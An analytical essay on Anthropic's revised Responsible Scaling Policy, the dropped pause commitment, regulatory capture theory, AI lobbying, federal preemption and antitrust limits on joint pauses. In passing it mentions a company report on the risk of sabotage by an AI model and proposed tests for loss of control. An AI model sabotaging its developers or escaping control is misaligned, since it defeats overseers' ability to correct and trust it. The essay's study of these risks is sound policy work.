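Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, tying stricter safeguards to specified levels of capability. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outran the company's safety procedures.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic widened an exception to its own restrictions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen them in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, a footnote in the second version extended the exception to cover cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

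Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against the theft of its models and their use for chemical or biological weapons. It moved security strong enough to stop thieves working for a foreign state into its recommendations for the industry.

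Before this change, Anthropic started from a high standard that it could lower if competitors were careless, but now it starts from a lower one and promises to raise it in situations listed in an appendix. If Anthropic has a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay work as needed to make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It will also make a "significant effort" to copy a better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, but will not necessarily delay work to do so.

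Anthropic makes no promise to delay in a close race if even one competitor is careless. Yet that case motivated the change, and it is perhaps where outsiders would most want a promise. The condition about competitors is also hard to satisfy because Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of them, so one secretive laboratory could be enough to release it from the commitment.

Anthropic was already close to the threshold it changed. The old policy required a written case for how the company had controlled the risks once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, according to the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that line but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, two years of progress in one year. The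 company was not simply avoiding the work, since it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the threshold, but it no longer promises the written case.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. If it goes ahead with a model largely because rivals' systems are just as risky, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. A later update, in April 2026, gave the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewer.

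### Why a company might refuse to pause alone

Anthropic mainly argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If one company stops to improve its safeguards while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently voiced a similar concern, suggesting that no company could slow AI development alone without help from regulators.

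Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests proved too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the models were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models came out before the trials ended. Anthropic might also need security that, according to a RAND report cited in the announcement, no company can provide alone.

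The policy had some success before this. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build better filters against dangerous requests, which it turned on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. These rivals matched the least burdensome parts, much as in the early months of the two-outcome example above, when keeping the safeguard still looked worthwhile.

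A company that argues against pausing alone assumes it is more careful than the rivals that would carry on without it, and any company can believe that about itself. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic's leaders "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave a similar account in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), but also cited commercial incentives. If the leaders of several companies think this way, their distrust of one another is enough to keep the race going.

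The argument also treats a pause as all or nothing. A company that stopped for years would lose its influence, but one that delayed a release by a few weeks would lose much less, as Gan's figures indicated. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have moved governments to act, a benefit the policy leaves out. They doubt that a published report calling the risk unacceptable would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway.

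### The statement of November 2026

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The statement declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using its reputation for safety to win over the public, its staff and future shareholders after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

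The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the mathematician Peter Scholze and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Some, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI development should slow down, while others, such as Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the chip company Extropic, want it to go faster. They could not agree on what Anthropic should have done instead, and some would presumably have opposed a pause, but they agree that the company's conduct differs from its image.

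The word "quietly" is hard to defend for the February change, because Anthropic announced it the same day, called it a comprehensive rewrite and published its reasons. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* links the complaint to the dropped commitment to pause, which fairly describes what the company gave up. Fortune (2026) had also concluded in June that the new policy left Anthropic significantly less constrained by its own rules.

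The charge fits the earlier policy better. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding, and did not correct people who believed this, although the footnote had always made the promise conditional. People who joined the company or publicly defended it because of that promise have a real grievance.

### Whether companies have used the clauses

There appears to be no public case of a company formally invoking a competitor clause to weaken a safeguard. OpenAI's use of its clause would be the easiest to detect, because the company promised to announce any adjustment, while Meta's would be nearly impossible to detect. Anthropic rewrote its policy before it needed the exception. This had a similar effect on its future obligations, but Anthropic did not have to show that any particular rival had crossed a threshold.

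Companies have also lowered their standards without a clause that provided for it. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications of their models, but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. "Boy oh boy has that changed," Max Tegmark, the institute's founder and chair, told Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reversals are consistent with each company giving up its ban as rivals won contracts, but governments' demand for AI was growing at the same time and could also have caused them.

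### Dishonest or candid

A conditional promise can be more useful than an unconditional one that nobody believes. But firms need to see whether their rivals have stopped, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. The companies have not agreed on how to verify a pause. The auditors in the September accord report to each company's own board, so rivals would learn little from them.

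Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to think that admitting the limits was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. A firm that keeps an unrealistic promise has a motive to argue that its model has not crossed the threshold. On this view, a public clause is candid, even if disappointing. A company legally required to publish a framework has another reason to promise only what it is sure it will do.

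Rivals' behaviour justifies dropping only those safeguards that put a firm at a disadvantage if it adopts them alone. Williams and Freund suggest promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of its competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks were weakest on governance, where a firm loses little by acting alone. Competition is a real constraint on pausing for a year, but it does not explain why a company would decline to let its board stop a release.

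A company can also do more than its rules require. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. That autumn an OpenAI spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026), and in November Anthropic announced a delay of its own. Both companies accepted delays that their competitors had not agreed to match. But each chose when to stop and when to resume, whereas Anthropic's 2023 policy had tried to settle in advance when it would have to stop.

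## How self-regulation can delay or shape the law

Companies that set their own rules for when to pause can also influence whether a legislature ever requires pauses by law. Economists and political scientists have studied this influence for decades, mostly in older industries.

### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $1 a year and earns five companies $20 million each. No household will hire a lobbyist to save a dollar, but each company would willingly spend $1 million to keep the rule. Stigler was thinking mainly of rules that keep out new competitors or keep prices high.

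Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought people alleged capture too easily, since an industry can also benefit from a good rule. They defined capture as an industry repeatedly and intentionally steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A critic therefore has to explain what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it and that the industry intended this and worked for it.

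Carpenter also described "corrosive" capture, in which companies push for weaker rules instead of rules that block competitors. Most critics of voluntary AI commitments fear this kind. Corrosive capture is hard to prove when no law passes, because critics have to compare the present with what would have happened under a law that was never written.

### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Companies can forestall a law by giving the public part of what it wants. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this as a three-step game in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). The firms first choose how much to do voluntarily. The public then decides whether to spend money and effort campaigning for a law. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a compulsory standard.

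Some invented numbers show how the firms reason. Suppose a safety level of x, on a scale from 0 to 10, is worth 20x − x² to the public, so each improvement is worth less than the last. Each unit of safety costs the firms 5. A campaign would win a law that sets the level at 6, which is worth 84 to the public, or 64 after the 20 it would spend on the campaign. The firms would pay 30 to comply and another 15 to fight the law.

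A voluntary level of 4 is also worth 64 to the public, so at any level slightly above 4 a campaign is no longer worth its cost. The firms choose a level just above 4 and pay about 20 instead of 45. The public gets a lower level than the 6 the law would have set, but it is no worse off because nobody has to pay for a fight over the law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett proved that, under certain conditions, self-regulation that prevents a law leaves both sides at least as well off.

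The firms do this much only because the threat of a law is real. If a campaign cost the public 50, a law would leave the public with 34, and the firms would need to go only to about 1.9. If a campaign cost more than 84, they would do nothing. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in American data. Firms cut their toxic releases more where the threat of regulation was greater, which they measured by membership of conservation groups.

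This favorable result assumes that firms can't change the cost of a campaign, but they may be able to raise it through lobbying, election spending or a rule that moves the decision to a more distant legislature. Raising that cost from 20 to 50 would save the firms about 11 in safety work and leave the public 30 worse off. Voluntary measures may also weaken the law that a campaign could win. If legislators would settle for a level of 5 because the firms seem to be handling the problem, a campaign would leave the public with 55, and the firms could stop at 3.3.

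The public also has to be able to see what the firms do. If they announce a level of 4 but deliver only 1, the public gets 19 instead of 64 and has no reason to campaign until it finds out. This is a serious problem for AI because researchers who score companies' promises depend mostly on what the companies publish.

### The channels of influence

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report on 17 interviews about how companies influence AI policy, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Interviewees saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

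| Channel | How it works | Interviews naming it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | They lobby officials and meet them privately | 13 |
| Academic capture | They fund researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | They release or withhold facts about their systems selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to executives' prestige or technical reputation | 7 |
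| Media capture | Companies influence journalists and news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | They give money or favours to politicians | 4 |

Several interviewees saw safety frameworks and the 2023 White House commitments as ways to set the agenda, because a company that publishes a standard gives legislators a starting point. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful. Interviewees also described influence through staffing, with AI companies hiring lobbying firms full of former congressional aides and outside funders paying for government posts. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry, who helped found Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the European Union's AI Act that would have covered the company.

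The counts show how many experts worried about each channel of industry influence, but they do not measure its effect on policy. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or no rules, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. The interviewees included nobody from the leading developers, who might have disagreed, and the low count for donations predates the large election spending of 2026.

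In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles around major AI events for signs of corporate influence. They identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can document what companies tried to do, but it is much weaker evidence that an attempt changed a rule.

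### The Boeing 737 MAX

SEC staff knew of warning signs at Bear Stearns but did little about them. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the regulator lacked some of the facts it needed because it relied on Boeing to supply them.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft design is safe, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing paid roughly 1,500 people in this role, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of respondents had perceived potential "undue pressure".

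The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as originally planned. Some of the FAA officials responsible for judging the system did not know about the change. MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

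In 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The public was clearly harmed, but the evidence of intent covers only one system. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which doesn't prove that the company planned to take over the agency. Manufacturers had also lobbied for more delegation of certification work, and Congress expanded it in October 2018, but the FAA had already approved the MAX by then.

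Delegation itself was defensible. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself, and American airlines had an excellent safety record in the decade before the crashes. But too few people at the FAA could tell when Boeing's account was incomplete. The companies that signed the White House accord face even less oversight, since no agency has to approve a model before release.

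### Who supplies the evidence on AI

AI companies' submissions to federal agencies are an obvious place to look for evidence that the companies dominate regulators through superior information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI consultations. The study left out comments shorter than two pages and consultations that never led to a government response.

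Businesses cited less evidence than universities, civil society groups, government bodies or trade associations. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research papers about eight times as often. Trade associations cited laws about three times as often as individual firms did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

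The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators. But a citation count doesn't measure how much a comment persuaded them. Earlier research they discuss found that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. A company can also make its case in private meetings. Only the company has the most valuable information about an unreleased model, so there is no outside source to cite for it.

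The result is awkward for companies that ask legislators to wait for better evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares such requests to a tactic of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries that it calls the "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry spreads doubt about a risk until the time for action has passed. Tran and colleagues also see a possible delay tactic when companies call for evidence but supply little of it. Their data can't show motives, though, and people with no stake in the industry also worry about legislating too early.

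### The unpublished review framework

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary review of frontier models, which is often cited as a rule that the industry helped to write. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Under the order, the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for review are classified.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had yet to see the framework's details before a briefing on 4 August. Both accounts can be true if the companies commented on an early draft and did not see the final version. No public account appears to identify a passage that the White House changed at a company's request.

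The government and the laboratories were sometimes at odds. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) recalls that in the weeks before the framework was due, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 gradually over two weeks. De Mooy infers that the laboratories cooperated because resisting would have hurt them more. On that reading, the government had at least as much power over the companies as they had over it.

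Because the framework's text is secret, outsiders cannot judge whether it serves the public less well than it should, which is the first thing Carpenter and Moss would ask. About 100 organisations had early access to models, but the government had not published how it chose them. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers. The documented facts are that three large companies had a chance to comment and most others did not.

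### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying is easier to trace because American law requires companies to report what they spend on it. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $2.11 million, Nvidia spent $2.15 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, each a company record.

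These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods, which prevent an exact comparison between Nvidia and the other two. Such sums are not unusual for large technology companies. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

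Companies have to list the subjects they lobbied on, but not which side they took. OpenAI's list included safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Lobbying on safety oversight could mean supporting a law or trying to soften one. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who believes the lobbying has been "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support. Her inference is informed, but the filings alone can't confirm it.

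The political groups that spent money on the November 2026 elections were more open about their aims. Leading the Future wants a single, light set of national rules, while Public First wants stricter oversight. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compared their results shortly after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

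| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41 | 10 |

Brockman gave his money personally, and both OpenAI and Anthropic stress that they are independent of the groups, according to Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Anthropic, however, supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found. Public First's spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a non-profit, who told Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

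The win counts are weak evidence of influence, since Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its clearest success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. The group's network spent $8 million against him in a primary for the House of Representatives, but he had more outside AI money behind him, as Public First spent $15 million in his favour. Other legislators may have taken his defeat as a warning, but nobody has shown that any of them changed a vote because of it.

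The spending also did not always win candidates' agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

Money can do more to stop a law than to pass one. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, so 41 senators can block them. In the forestalling model, donations that secure those 41 votes make a law harder to win, so companies need to do less voluntarily to keep the public from campaigning for one.

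### Federal preemption

Campaigners who can't persuade Congress can currently try California or New York, but a federal law that preempts state laws would close that route. The effect on safety depends on whether Congress replaces the state laws with anything.

The first major attempt to preempt state AI laws offered little in return. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) describes the vote as a defeat for the AI companies. Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns against preemption. A second attempt to attach preemption to an unrelated bill also failed.

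President Trump then turned to executive action, ordering the attorney general in December 2025 to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard and argued that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's.

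Colorado is the clearest example of a state retreating. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over its 2024 AI law. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the public. EPIC objected that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). xAI's lawsuit documents its intent, and the law did move in the direction the company wanted. But Colorado had already postponed the original law once, and some critics thought it unworkable. Calling this capture would require showing that the new version serves the public worse and that the pressure, and not doubts about the old law, brought it about.

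Technology firms disagree about whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that policy analysts at a Washington event in May 2026 said major technology firms were increasingly lobbying for preemption. OpenAI wanted only federal regulation, while Anthropic supported the stricter laws of New York and California. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state requirements cost small businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objecting to a three-year freeze: "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

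That freeze came from a draft bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Unlike the 2025 proposal, it offered binding duties in exchange. States would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI systems but could still regulate how people use them. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, and could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

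After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her later bill with Obernolte, so that it would displace only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month and that Trahan may go ahead without him. After more than a year of trying, supporters of preemption had not got a statute through Congress.

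### From voluntary standard to law

The signers of the September accord wrote that its four layers might one day become law. The Cato Institute's paper calls the accord a "valuable building block" for regulation and notes that it resembles some of the proposals in Congress. But the Obernolte–Trahan draft required outside audits almost four months before the accord was signed, so that idea cannot have come from the accord.

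The draft would give its licensed auditors full access to a company's records, staff and systems, while the accord lets each company settle the terms of its audit. If Congress passed the accord's version, critics could point to a specific weakening and look for evidence that the signers had asked for it. By early December, however, Trahan was strengthening the FRONTIER Act by adding audits and disclosures for AI systems that help to build their successors.

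Safety frameworks are a better example of a company practice that could become law, since the June draft would require large developers to publish one. Voluntary action clearly shaped this part of the bill, but it may not have harmed the public, because the draft adds outside checks and penalties to documents that companies could previously rewrite at will. Each company would still write its own plan, which is a weakness carried over from the voluntary frameworks.

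The evidence that the accord was meant to forestall a law is mostly its timing. The companies signed after a summer of accidents and five weeks before an election in which AI was a major issue, when the threat of regulation was rising. The forestalling model predicts voluntary action at such a moment, but so does the simpler explanation that the accidents alarmed the companies too. Trump used the accord as an argument against regulation, telling reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But he had resisted new safety rules before the accord, so it may have done more to give him a new argument than to change his position.

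Meta's conduct is the most suggestive. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the company had also planned to put $65 million into two groups that spend on state elections. A company following the forestalling model would do both, offering some voluntary safety while making a stricter law harder to pass. No published document links the two decisions.

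### What governments need from companies

Defenders of industry involvement reply that governments must work with companies to learn enough to legislate. Wei and colleagues accept much of this argument. They consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, and call it capture only when it produces rules that unjustly favour private interests.

The history of AI rules supports the reply. Earlier proposals covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, often 10²⁶ operations, because officials could measure it in advance. De Mooy points out that developers can now make a model much more capable after its main training run without crossing that threshold. A law that fixed the number in 2023 would now be out of date, and the people who build the models were well placed to see why.

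But officials can learn from companies without letting them decide how much risk the public should accept. They can also learn from others, as the universities' well-documented comments suggest. De Mooy's model is the way the United States has long controlled encryption exports. The government kept its assessment methods secret but published the key lengths that triggered its rules, so every company knew whether the rules applied to it. Officials could regulate AI the same way, with public thresholds that they update as the technology changes.

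The government would need staff who can check what companies tell it. The June draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing unit, $300 million over three years. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests the money would matter as much as the wording of the law.

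## The charge that binding safety rules would protect the largest AI companies

A company that asks for a law may want to hamper its competitors more than to protect the public. Stigler described this kind of capture, in which industries use regulation to keep newcomers out. Critics of binding AI rules made the charge repeatedly in 2026. If they are right, replacing voluntary commitments with law would help entrench the leading companies.

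### Raising rivals' costs

Raising rivals' costs is a tactic in which a firm backs a rule because it burdens competitors more than the firm itself. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described it in 1983. The firm may lose money on the rule itself but still gain overall if it wins its competitors' customers.

An audit or licence requirement can protect the largest companies because its cost can be fixed, like that of certification for DNA suppliers. Suppose a law makes every AI developer pay $20 million a year for an outside audit. One developer has annual revenue of $65 billion, the pace that Kahn (2026) reported for Anthropic in August in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Another has annual revenue of $200 million. The audit costs the large firm 0.03% of its revenue and the small firm 10%. If the small firm's profit margin was 8% before the audit,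 it now loses money and closes.

Suppose half of its customers, worth $100 million a year, move to the large firm, which keeps 30% of the new sales as profit. The large firm gains $30 million from a rule that cost it $20 million. If only a quarter of the customers move there, it gains $15 million and ends up $5 million worse off.

But if a rule delayed the large firm's own products and cost it 1% of a year's sales, the firm would lose $650 million. That is more than three times the small firm's total sales, so taking all of the small firm's customers would not make up the loss. An incumbent seeking protection would therefore want rules that require a lot of paperwork but don't delay its products.

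Evaluators who work inside a company may cost far more than $20 million. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be one of its evaluators. That is $200 million a year, which is 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue but equals the entire revenue of the small firm in the example.

Binding safety rules attract odd allies for a reason the economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983. Baptists and bootleggers both gained when American towns banned Sunday sales of alcohol, because the Baptists wanted less drinking and the bootleggers wanted Sunday customers to themselves. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applied the idea to Dario Amodei, complaining that in AI "the preacher and the bootlegger are one and the same". But a mixed motive doesn't make a rule bad, since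 whether Sunday closing reduced drunkenness depended on what drinkers did, not on who had paid for the campaign.

### The dispute over slowing down

The charge was familiar before the autumn. In June Amodei proposed compulsory testing of frontier models for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. In August David Sacks called the company's strategy "regulatory capture" and warned that models would be held up awaiting approval from a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences.

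The argument intensified on 12 September, three days after OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the improvement of AI models in three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic adopted this step immediately and asked governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that the second step would require the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

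*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a variation within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg did not want to take part in a joint slowdown, according to *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026).

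Sacks answered on 13 September in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked, without a waiver or evaluators to police competitors who were nowhere near it. Self-interest also gave them a reason to be careful, he said, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to huge lawsuits. He wrote that slowing down would earn them goodwill, and that if they didn't, everyone would know the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

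Anthropic passed that test eleven weeks later, when it briefly delayed its next training run with no waiver and no new law. Sacks noted that the two companies claimed a widening lead, which fits awkwardly with his argument, because firms that are pulling ahead have little to gain from a barrier against rivals who are falling behind. In a Townhall column, Erick Erickson made the capture charge on the opposite assumption, that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and will catch up unless Washington intervenes. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had written nearly all of the column.

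Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said at Georgetown University that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" together, The Indian Express reported. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Each request could make the other more valuable, because new rules could keep challengers out while the exemption let the incumbents stop competing with each other.

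Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had a more specific objection about who gets to judge. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he recalled that in 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules. It approved three rating firms and never published criteria that a fourth could meet. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings, and the raters went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but thought a few dominant companies should not write them. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest too, though that does not change the history he cites.

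Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and blamed a status quo in which a handful of companies race without restraint. But he objected that Amodei, who was proposing to set the pace, ran the company that was winning. On this view, suspicion of Anthropic is a reason for governments to write stricter rules themselves.

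### Whether companies need an antitrust waiver

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this group, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

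The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. A company that stops alone faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A formal agreement to stop carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, who would test models and trigger pauses. That would be easier to defend than a formal agreement, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause credible, such as verification and consequences for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists.

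Courts may not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called that argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. A friendly federal government could not remove the risk by itself, because state attorneys general can bring their own cases and private plaintiffs can claim triple damages. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly concluded in *AI Pacing Agreements* that existing statutes only partly protect such agreements.

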